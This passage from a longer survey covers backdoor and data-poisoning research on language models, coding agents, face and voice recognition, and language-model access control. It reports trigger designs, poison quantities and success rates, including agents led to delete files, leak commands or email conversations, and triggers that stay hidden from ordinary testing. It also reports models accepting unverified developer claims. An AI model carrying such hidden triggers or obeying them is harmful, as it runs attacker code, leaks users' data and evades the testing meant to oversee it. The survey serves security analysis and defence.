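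The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker always needed 0.1% of the text, a share used in earlier work, he would need about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, and the number would keep growing with each new generation of models. If 250 documents are always enough, his work stays the same while developers collect text from more places where he could publish his documents.

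A fixed count also makes it harder to defend a model by filtering its training data. If an attacker publishes 1,000 documents and the filter removes three quarters of them, 250 still remain.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution by clean text. They found the same pattern with other payloads. In one experiment, they resumed pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate.

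The figure of 250 is less general than the pattern, because the researchers used a very simple payload and measured it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data.

### From web text to a command on the user's machine

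Hu and colleagues at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere studied both questions. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. They assumed an attacker who could add web documents but knew nothing about the rest of the process.

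One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic". The researchers invented the paths, but such paths could occur naturally on a real company's machines, and the victim's own request would then supply the trigger.

Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, and stated as a fact that the trigger goes with the command. The conversations worked far worse, even though they look more like what an agent does. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the success rate with the path trigger was 92.7% for the factual documents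 and 3.2% for the conversations. They suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned way of responding but leave a learned "fact" uncorrected. The factual documents are also harder to filter out because they have no telltale format.

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor more effective. Immediately after pre-training, the success rate with the path trigger averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across training runs. After fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. This is probably because the pre-trained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Once it learned to write commands in that format, it could also write the attacker's command.

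Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, poisoned models of all sizes gave the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses without the trigger. The trigger worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

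### What the 92.7% success rate means

For each test request, Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses with some randomness and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. They also reported the share of individual responses that contained it. The table gives both figures for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | At least one of 32 responses | Individual responses |
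|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Someone who makes one request containing the path trigger would therefore get the malicious command about half the time. Even a much weaker backdoor could score above 90% on the 32-response measure. If each response independently had an 8% chance of containing the command, the chance that at least one of 32 responses would contain it would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%.

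The two columns also show that some requests are much more vulnerable than others. If every request with the path trigger had the same 50.9% chance of a hit per response, practically all of them would produce at least one hit in 32 responses, yet about 7% produced none. With the rare string, an equal 1.8% chance per response would lead about 44% of requests to produce at least one hit. Only 10.5% did, so the hits were concentrated in a small group of requests.

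Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who would accept access to any machine at a company, but the lower figure is more relevant to a single request on a single machine. Both figures count commands that the model wrote. The test didn't run them, but another language model judged that 98.5% of a sample with the path trigger would have worked.

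The attack also used much more poison than the gibberish experiments. To poison 0.1% of the text, the attacker had to place about 500,000 of the factual documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string produced the command for 1.4% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter agent, but in only 0.07% of individual responses. With 250 documents, no finished agent produced it. These runs don't support the idea that 250 documents are enough to plant a working command in an agent.

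These experiments also don't establish how many poisoned documents are enough, because each was a single run and the results were erratic. One 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents had a 20.8% success rate with the rare string on the 32-response measure. Three models of the same size, trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents mixed into a larger body of text, had rates between 0.3% and 9.4%.

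### Poisoned coding agents

An attacker who publishes a finished model can train it on as much poisoned data as he likes. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Syros and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well this works with the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Both versions are small enough to run on an ordinary user's computer.

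The fine-tuning data combined about 2,400 solved coding tasks with poisoned examples equal to 25% or 50% of that number. The trigger was in material the agent read during an ordinary task. One payload deleted the project's files, another installed a program that leaked every command run on the machine, and the third opened a remote connection for the attacker. An attempt counted as a success only if the payload ran and had its intended effect, which is a stricter test than looking for a command in the model's output.

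The attack success rate was between 85.9% and 100% on tasks similar to the training data. On five open-source projects outside the training data, it was between 32.7% and 63.4% with less poisoned data and between 84.1% and 94.8% with more. The models rarely ran a payload without the trigger. Other studies can overstate a backdoor's reliability if they test it on tasks like the attacker's own.

The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of terminal tasks, fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. Syros and colleagues then gave it a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, which raised the score to 35.6%, so someone choosing between the original and poisoned models on this benchmark would pick the poisoned one. The attack success rate after this extra training was 96.2%, slightly higher than before it. The 9-billion-parameter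 model's score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%.

Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned examples this reasoning acknowledged the trigger. Without those acknowledgements, success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and to zero for the larger one. A person who read the reasoning might therefore notice the attack, even if the agent's final message mentioned only the task. However, Syros and colleagues think larger models might be able to learn the backdoor without the acknowledgements.

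The success rate also depended on the harness. The poisoned examples used the format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in that harness one of the payloads succeeded in 97.0% of attempts with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands through a differently structured tool call, the rates were 37.3% and 63.0%. An attacker can also deliberately restrict the backdoor to one harness. In a further experiment, the trigger worked only if the harness offered a particular tool that Claude Code has. A security team testing the models in another harness, Pi, would have found almost nothing wrong. The trigger never worked there, and without it the larger model produced the payload in 2% of attempts and the smaller model never did.

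### Input length as a trigger

Input length alone can trigger a backdoor. Current language models process many tokens at once, so they need separate information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". That information also reflects how long the input is. Wen and colleagues, at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, used this to plant backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length.

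A news classifier trained with only 90 poisoned examples gave the attacker's label to an average of 91.43% of inputs with the trigger length. A clean model gave that label to about 25%, because it was the correct label for roughly a quarter of the articles. To find out what activated the backdoor, the researchers changed only the position numbers of inputs too short to trigger it. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, but tripling the spacing between positions activated the backdoor every time, so the model was responding to the distances between tokens.

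In an agent, this means a user can set off the backdoor just by carrying on a conversation. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write a tool call that would email the conversation to an attacker once it became long enough. The model did this correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The last group had only 32 conversations, and the researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of each email with the real conversation. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

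The models also learned the length limit imprecisely. In a test where the backdoor made the model reveal the developer's hidden instructions, the limit was 64 tokens, but the model revealed them in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in all cases only at 67 tokens.

Wen and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that activates only when a message is long and contains a rare word. Length alone would make a poor forged identity trigger, because anyone can write a long message, but also requiring the word makes the trigger much more selective. A tester who discovered the word but tried it only in short messages would probably conclude that it was harmless.

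### Whether later training removes the backdoor

The best-known earlier work on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors survived subsequent clean safety training. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger and colleagues had not planted them during pre-training.

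Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor from pre-training can also survive later training. On the 32-response measure, success with the path trigger in the largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Success with the rare string fell from 13.1% to 10.5% over the same stages.

Backdoors also persist in agents when the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes *BadAgent*, a 2024 study of agents that used operating systems, browsed websites and shopped online. The attack success rate generally stayed above 90% after further fine-tuning on clean data. The attack needed no more than 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments.

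Later training weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the backdoor that switched languages slowly faded, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had been backdoored to reveal its hidden instructions, training it to classify news. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model that had never been poisoned, so the developer would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

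These experiments all used smaller models and less post-training than the leading commercial models. Hu and colleagues used only 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate rose with model size in their tests, but the largest model they trained had 4 billion parameters. Some developers also train models on high-quality text after pre-training, and the effect of this on backdoors is unknown.

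Backdoors probably survive training on clean data because that data rarely contains the trigger, which is also why rare words made good triggers in BERT. An experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this explanation. They added correctly labelled examples with the trigger length. With 20 such examples, a backdoor that required one exact length still worked 96.88% of the time, but with 100 the rate fell to 78.12%. A backdoor that accepted any length above a limit was harder to remove and still worked 94.90% of the time with 100 examples. A developer who knew the trigger could add many more such examples on purpose, but ordinary post-training data includes them only by chance.

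## Forged identity in face and voice recognition

The example of reading glasses that open the office door comes from 2017 experiments by Chen and colleagues. Later researchers extended the idea to other everyday objects, to voices, and to triggers that match almost any enrolled person.

### The target, the key and the inputs

Chen and colleagues define the attacker by a target label (the identity he wants), a secret key, and a rule that turns the key into a family of inputs. If the key is a pair of glasses, the family is every photograph of anyone wearing them. The attacker needs a family because he usually can't give the system an image file. He has to stand in front of a camera, and the light, the angle and his expression differ each time.

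In one scenario, a building has replaced badges with face recognition, and an insider adds a few mislabelled photographs to the training data. He doesn't need to know what kind of model the company uses or see the rest of the data.

The researchers tested this on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from online videos. One kind of key was a single photograph of a face. The attacker added five slightly altered copies of it to the training set, labelled with the target's name. In each of ten repetitions, the model gave the target's name to the original photograph and to every new altered copy. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model.

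Five photographs is very few, but the test was easy because the test images were nearly identical to the poisoned ones. The alterations changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. A new photograph of the same face would differ far more, so the result doesn't establish that the person in the photograph could walk up to a camera and get in.

The other kind of key was a pattern, such as a pair of glasses, which the researchers drew onto photographs of many different people. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned photographs were enough for a success rate above 90%, even when the glasses in the training photographs were faint enough to be hard to notice. Wearing the wrong glasses never worked. Thin black frames were much less effective, and a medium-sized pair succeeded only 22.13% of the time with 115 faint examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better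 because they covered more of the area around the eyes.

The 57 poisoned images would be only about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the set, but roughly 11% of those under a typical target's name, since the set averages about 470 images per person. Nobody could look through the whole set, but someone who checked only the chief executive's folder might well notice the poisoned images, because they would show strangers.

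Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses, photographing five friends from five angles in a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses. They tested the backdoor on one friend at a time, training the model on photographs of the other four and on edited images. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned photographs were enough for two of the friends to succeed from every angle, but the other three still failed from at least one angle with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, but with 80 poisoned photographs every friend succeeded from at least one angle, which may be enough for an intruder who can turn his head and try again.

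### Everyday objects as triggers

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) collected 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects. They trained three common face recognition models on these photographs, labelling the ones that contained a chosen object with the target's name.

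The table gives results for VGG16, one of the models. In the middle column, the attacker poisoned a quarter of all the training photographs. In the right-hand column, the attacker was weaker and could tamper only with photographs of 10 of the 75 people the model had to recognize.

| Trigger | Success, a quarter of all photographs poisoned | Success, access to 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
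| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 85% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 97% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | Not tested |

The earrings failed because of their position. Their size was an unlikely cause, since the tattoos were about as small. When Wenger and colleagues used image editing to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered its rate to 72%. A face recognition model learns to rely on the middle of the face and relies little on the edges, where hair and background vary, so a trigger there has little effect on the result. The earrings also reduced the model's accuracy on clean photographs from 100% to 92%.

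Models trained on photographs edited to show people wearing sunglasses or bandanas also responded to people wearing real ones, so the attacker doesn't have to photograph anyone wearing the object. Blurring and compressing the test photographs did little to stop the larger triggers, and four published methods of detecting backdoors performed poorly.

Two results are less favourable to the attacker. The attack required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, a far larger share than in Chen and colleagues' tests, though the training set was also far smaller. The damage to accuracy also depended on the model. In DenseNet, another of the three models, most of the triggers that worked cut accuracy on clean inputs from 100% to between 90% and 94%. A company that tested the model before installing it would probably notice the drop.

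Sunglasses are a weak trigger at border control because officers can tell a traveller to take them off. For such places, *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) proposes facial expressions as triggers, including a smile, arched eyebrows and a slightly open mouth. A smile would be a poor choice, however, because other travellers smile too and could activate the backdoor by accident. *FIDA* (2026) uses make-up and eyebrow shape, on the reasoning that a camera is less likely to blur away a large facial feature than a fine pattern of pixels. It adds that this alone doesn't establish that the trigger would work in uncontrolled conditions.

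### Identification and verification

The models described so far determine who a person is, a task known as identification. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a person is who he claims to be. For example, a bank customer gives an account number and speaks a sentence, and the system compares the recording only with the one on file for that account.

Many current systems do either task without a fixed list of names. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process, in which a model converts a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features. The system stores this embedding at enrolment. When someone later asks to come in, the system computes a new embedding and measures its similarity to each stored one, often by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they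 point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the faces as a match. A company can therefore enrol a new employee without retraining the model.

A backdoor therefore has to achieve different things in different systems:

| System | Normal operation | What the backdoor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Identification from a fixed list | The model picks a name | Make the model pick the target's name |
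| Identification by similarity | The system searches all stored embeddings for a match | Bring the trigger's embedding close to the target's |
| Verification | The system checks one stored embedding | Produce a match with whichever identity the intruder claims |

The case in the last row is the hardest for an attacker who wants to choose his victim later. The people who enrol are usually not in the training data, so he can't attach the trigger to their names in advance and needs one that will match them anyway.

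### A face that matches everyone

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, built such a trigger out of the attacker's own face. Write *c(q, e)* for the model's decision on whether a new photograph *q* and an enrolled photograph *e* show the same person. With the backdoor, the model should behave as follows:

- *c(q, e)* = yes if *q* and *e* show the same person;
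- *c(q, e)* = yes if *q* shows the attacker, whoever is in *e*;
- *c(q, e)* = no in all other cases.

The attacker could then type in any employee's number, look into the camera and pass as that employee, including one who joined after the attack.

The model learned from pairs of photographs labelled "same" or "different". In 1% to 3% of the pairs, the researchers replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same". They trained the model on photographs of 8,077 people and tested it on photographs of 5,749 others. Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. The test photographs came from different cameras and lighting conditions than the training photographs.

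With 3% of the pairs poisoned, a single photograph of the attacker matched between 85.11% and 98.23% of the enrolled people. The lowest figure came from a side-view photograph, while most of the attacker's training pictures showed him from the front. With three different photographs to try, the attacker matched about 99% of people, compared with 1.5% to 2.7% in a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 93.15% to 94.36%, compared with 94.51% for the clean model.

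Guo, Tondi and Barni state that the attack assumes the attacker controls the entire training process. This is true when a company buys a finished model from a dishonest supplier, but not when an insider can add only a few photographs to the training data.

### A voice that matches everyone

Voice systems mostly compare embeddings with a fixed formula, which makes a universal trigger harder to plant. Training pulls the embeddings of one speaker's recordings together and pushes those of different speakers apart, so a trigger that matched everyone would have to be close to all of them at once.

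In *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) added the same faint tone to recordings of every speaker in the training data. In three of four tests, the trained system then accepted the tone as a match for almost no speakers. In the fourth, it accepted the tone for 99.5% of speakers, but the system also became much less accurate. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, rose from 12.0% to 21.1%.

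The attacker sorts the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gives each group its own tone. An intruder who knows nothing about the victim then plays all 20 tones in turn, hoping one matches. At least one tone matched for 45.0% to 63.5% of enrolled speakers, and the equal error rate rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. But a bank that locks the account after three failed attempts would stop most of these intrusions.

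Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, reduced the number of triggers to one. The trigger is a spoken sentence about three seconds long, in an artificial voice close to the average of many real ones. It is moderately similar to everybody's voice before training, so training has to raise the similarity by less. They poisoned six openly available models, enrolled 310 speakers who were not in the training data, and counted a match when the similarity exceeded 0.75. In the main test, the trigger matched between 72.4% and 100% of speakers, depending on the model.

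Even without poisoning, the same sentence matched 52.2% of speakers in one model and 64.1% in another, called ECAPA. Poisoning raised ECAPA's rate only to 79.6%, so most of the danger came from a weakness the model already had. In three other models, the rate without poisoning was zero, so the backdoor accounts for the whole effect. The researchers used the same threshold for every model, which may have been too lenient for some.

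Played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone up to a metre away, the trigger usually matched more than 80% of speakers. Over a phone call, it matched more than 60% on average. The researchers ran the models themselves on the recordings they received, so they did not test a real bank's system.

The main tests used a large amount of poison, with the trigger making up 15% of each speaker's audio. At that level, the attack's success rate against one model, D-Vector, was 100%, but it fell to zero once the trigger's share dropped below 9%. Three other models were less sensitive to the drop, and the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time against some of them when the share was 1%.

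*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) pursues the same goal in a voice model that compares recordings in pairs. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead targeted chosen people, up to 50 at once, using clicking sounds as triggers. Their success rates reached 95.04% in identification. For verification, they found the training speaker who sounded most like the victim and targeted that speaker instead. This worked up to 90% of the time when the two voices were very similar, so people with unusual voices may be safer.

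### Why the false match rate does not reveal the backdoor

Buyers of biometric systems pay close attention to the false match rate, the share of ordinary impostor attempts that a system wrongly accepts. Suppose a company tests a new gate by having 10,000 people each claim to be somebody else, and the gate admits 5 of them, a false match rate of 0.05%. Suppose the gate also has a backdoor and admits 90% of impostors who carry the trigger. These numbers are invented, but a 90% success rate is typical of the experiments above.

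If none of the 10,000 testers carries the trigger, the test measures only how the gate treats people without it. A gate with no backdoor and the same ordinary error rate would also admit about 5 of them. An intruder with the trigger is 1,800 times as likely to get in as an ordinary impostor, but the test results would be the same whatever that number was.

Some testers might carry the trigger by chance. If a share *q* of them do, the expected false match rate is

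(1 − *q*) × 0.0005 + *q* × 0.9

If one person in 100,000 happens to own the right glasses, the measured rate would be 0.0509% instead of 0.05%. In about nine tests out of ten, nobody would be wearing them. The measured rate would double only if about one tester in 1,800 wore the glasses, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose a rarer trigger.

A bigger test doesn't help much. With 100,000 testers, the company would expect about 50 ordinary false matches and one more from the backdoor. Random variation between tests is several times larger than this one extra match. Even if the extra match occurred, it would look like all the others unless somebody examined the photographs and wondered about the glasses.

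A stricter threshold may not keep the intruder out either. It lowers the false match rate because ordinary impostors who get in tend to score just above the threshold, but an intruder with a trigger can score much higher. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a single photograph as the key, the model's confidence in the false identity was close to 100%, so a threshold strict enough to reject it would also have turned away many honest employees.

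### Getting past the check without a backdoor in the recognition model

An attacker may find another part of an entry system easier to corrupt than the recognition model. Many systems first run an anti-spoofing check, which decides whether the camera is filming a live person or a photograph. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) plants a backdoor in this check. The poisoned training images show live faces with features from a chosen fake hidden in them, and the model learns to treat that fake as live. If the fake is a photograph of an employee, an intruder can hold it up and pass the check, and a recognition model that nobody has tampered with will correctly identify the employee's face.

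Attackers can also target enrolment. Chen, Shen and colleagues argue that poisoning a face recognition model's training data is often unrealistic, because outsiders rarely have access to it. In their attack, an insider wears a specially designed patch while registering his own face. The patch dominates the stored embedding, so anyone who later wears the same patch matches the insider's record. They tested the attack on six models, five commercial face recognition services and three devices, and success rates reached 100% in some settings.

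Like a tampered chat template, this attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, although its inventors call it a backdoor. Deleting the insider's record is enough to stop the attack. The entry log would also record every intrusion under the insider's name.

*Light Can Hack Your Face!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs no willing insider. The attacker installs lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice but leave coloured stripes in a camera's image. The victim registers under these lamps, and the attacker later stands under similar ones to pass as the victim. The attack succeeded within three attempts up to 88% of the time in simulation, but at most 40% of the time with real lamps and phones. The stripes become a true backdoor trigger if the company retrains its model on the striped photographs, but if it only stores the photographs for comparison, the fault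 is in the stored record.

### How close the experiments come to real systems

The badge scenario is dated because it assumes that a company trains its own model to recognize a fixed list of employees, which allows an insider's mislabelled photographs to affect the weights. If the company instead buys a finished model and only stores embeddings, the insider can corrupt records but not the model. A backdoor would then have to come from whoever trained the model or supplied the training data. Guo, Chen and colleagues consider this plausible for voice systems, because service providers need recordings of people with many accents and ages and may download them from public sources.

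The tests are also simpler than controlling entry to a real building. Wenger and colleagues' main models distinguished only 10 people, so even a clean model identified 10% of the test photographs as the target. Guo, Tondi and Barni's clean model matched the attacker's face with roughly 1% of strangers, about 20 times the rate of the invented gate above. *Trembling triggers* points out that earlier face recognition studies used identical triggers in training and testing, while the practical risk depends on how the model responds to triggers that only approximately match. For voices, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) notes that some attacks became much less effective when the speakers in testing differed from those in training.

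Most studies also test one component at a time. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*. In a complete system, the trigger has to survive the software that finds and straightens the face, and then the anti-spoofing check, before it reaches the comparison. A guard may also notice a visible trigger, such as coloured dots on the face.

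These obstacles make an attack harder, but the experiments with real glasses, loudspeakers and phone lines show that the physical step is feasible. It is less certain that an attacker can get access to the training data or the model.

There appears to be no well-documented case of an intruder using a planted trigger to pass a working face or voice check. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the entry log would record a successful intrusion as an ordinary visit by an authorized person.

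## Language models that judge identity or permission

A forged identity trigger at a door has to reach a camera or a microphone, but in a written request for access it only has to appear in the text. For example, a language model might decide whether to allow an employee's request to open a folder or an agent's request to run a command. If that model has a backdoor, an odd phrase in the request could serve as the trigger, like the reading glasses.

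A language model can take over authorization, with the login system supplying the requester's identity. It can also take over authentication, often with only the conversation as evidence.

### A model that returns allow or deny

In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Hasan (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, to decide permissions in a homework system. Seven rules govern who may do what. For example, a student may review homework only if it is submitted and ungraded, it has fewer than three reviews, and the student neither wrote it nor has already reviewed it.

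A program generated 10,000 artificial requests, used the rules to work out the right answer to each, and attached a short explanation. The researchers trained the model on a tenth of them to save computing power. In the published examples, a request names a user, an action and a resource, and the model returns a decision and a one-sentence reason.

The model made the right decision 98.5% of the time. Zisad and Hasan compared it with three traditional methods, which base permission on a person's role (14.5% correct), the wishes of a file's owner (27.5%) or attributes of the person and the resource (58.5%). These were weak baselines. All three got every grading request wrong, apparently because they couldn't check how many reviews a piece of homework had. The program that produced the right answers could check this and would have scored 100%.

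The results for requests to replace homework look odd. The model was right 92.1% of the time and each traditional method 7.9%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model refused every such request and the other methods granted every one. The model made no mistakes on the other six actions.

The explanations are also less informative than they seem. When user3 asked to submit a file called "hw1_by_user3", the model refused, saying that either the homework was already submitted or the user was not the author, so an auditor would not know which reason applied. Zisad and Hasan leave security threats against the model, such as prompt injection, for future work.

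### Deciding for a phone's owner

Written rules don't help when the right decision depends on what the user wants. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, studied smartphone permissions, such as whether a taxi app may use the microphone. They asked 307 people in the US and UK to describe their privacy preferences in a few sentences and then decide on requests from 14 well-known apps, yielding 14,682 decisions. Language models decided on the same requests, with and without the person's description.

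Without it, six models agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the requests. Agreement with individuals was lower, and the descriptions helped only a little:

| Model | Agreed with the user | Allowed what the user refused | Refused what the user allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no description | 66.49% | 16.36% | 17.15% |
| GPT-4o, with description | 70.42% | 10.43% | 19.15% |
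| Mistral Medium 3, no description | 67.40% | 10.09% | 22.52% |
| Mistral Medium 3, with description | 69.93% | 6.42% | 23.65% |

The participants' decisions were not always a good standard. They refused only 55% of the time on six requests that had no apparent benefit or were unrelated to the app's purpose. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. When participants who had disagreed with GPT-4o read its reasons, they preferred its decision in 49% of cases. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right in those cases or merely persuasive.

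They also tested a design in which the model decides only when it is confident and otherwise asks the user. With the strictest threshold for allowing and a looser one for refusing, GPT-4o decided 64.3% of the requests and never allowed anything the user had refused, but in 30% of its decisions it refused something the user had allowed.

This safeguard suits ordinary mistakes, which tend to come with low confidence. It may do little against a backdoor, because training on a trigger can make the model assign high confidence to the payload, as it did in Chen and colleagues' face recognition tests. Groschupp and colleagues assume that apps don't try to manipulate the model, so their results don't cover attacks.

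### A model that sets its own identity test

In both of those systems, something other than the model establishes who is asking. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested models without such a check. They told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each that the user was one of its developers, but supplied no evidence. All five models declined to accept the claim.

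The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. They prepared answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, without using the model, and asked the model to judge them.

| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
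| ChatGPT | Wrote one, but as a test of knowledge only | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and graded one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and graded one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and graded one | Accepted as the developer |

The test can't establish identity, however hard the questions are. Anyone can look up a public answer, and the model usually has no record to check a secret one against, so it can only judge whether the answer sounds right. Mistral's questions covered an undisclosed dataset and private details of its own deployment, and it accepted answers that the researchers had put together without access to either.

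Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the new status changed what the user could see or do. Both answered that it brought no new privileges. Llama claimed that it could see its own hidden settings, but it still refused to give out server names or keys. Some of its claims about its surroundings didn't match the Windows computer it was running on.

Abbas and Xu don't report how many times they ran the test on each model, so the table may not show how often each behaviour occurs. They also gave the models no tools to misuse. A model's statement about its own permissions doesn't verify them, just as Llama's statements about its settings didn't verify those settings.

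### Why a false identity need not give access

Qwen's verdict was mistaken, but it changed only the text of the conversation. An application's permissions normally depend on a login session or a key that the conversation can't alter, so such a mistake may not give anyone access.

Abbas and Xu describe how the mistake could become serious. Many agents save a summary of each conversation. If the summary records the user as a verified developer, a later step may treat that as fact and run a command that only developers may run. Abbas and Xu didn't observe this, and it could happen only if the application's designer let the model's text count as proof of identity.

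An intruder can also gain access when the system identifies him correctly. A model like LLMAC could receive the correct username and still return "allow" for an action that user isn't permitted to take. A text trigger could therefore make a model either accept a false identity or grant a permission that the true identity lacks. The reading glasses at the office door had only the first effect.

Three of the models that Abbas and Xu tested accepted a false identity without any trigger. A backdoor would still help an attacker, because one phrase would replace ten technical answers and work on a model that otherwise refuses false claims of identity.

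### One request and two models

Suppose a company's file assistant uses a language model to approve requests. The login system supplies the requester's account, the file system supplies the folder's name, and the requester types a reason. Only payroll staff may open the payroll folder. The company has two copies of the model, one clean and one with a backdoor that the company doesn't know about. The backdoor's trigger is the name of a project that doesn't exist.

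| Requester | Reason | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse contractor | Wants to check his hours | Deny | Deny |
| Warehouse contractor | Claims to be the payroll manager | Deny | Deny |
| Warehouse contractor | Wants to check his hours for the invented project | Deny | Allow |
| Payroll clerk | Monthly wages | Allow | Allow |

The contractor's claim alone fails with both models, because the login system has supplied his real account. The project name isn't a claim, and it has no effect on the clean model, which applies the rule about payroll staff. In the backdoored model, the name activates the planted rule, and the assistant opens the folder.

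The log would be more useful here than at the office door, because it would show that a warehouse contractor opened the payroll folder. A careful intruder would therefore use somebody else's account. But the log might also contain a reassuring explanation, such as that the contractor is helping with an audit. A model that learns its explanations from examples, as LLMAC did, could learn a false explanation along with the false decision.

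### The argument for a successful intrusion

The contractor gets into the folder only if four premises hold:

1. The model's output settles whether the system grants the request.
2. An attacker can influence the model's training or weights enough to plant a working backdoor.
3. The attacker can place the trigger in a request that the model reads.
4. No later check refuses what the model has allowed.

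The conclusion follows for any system that meets all four conditions. The main dispute is over how many systems do.

#### Does the model's output settle the decision?

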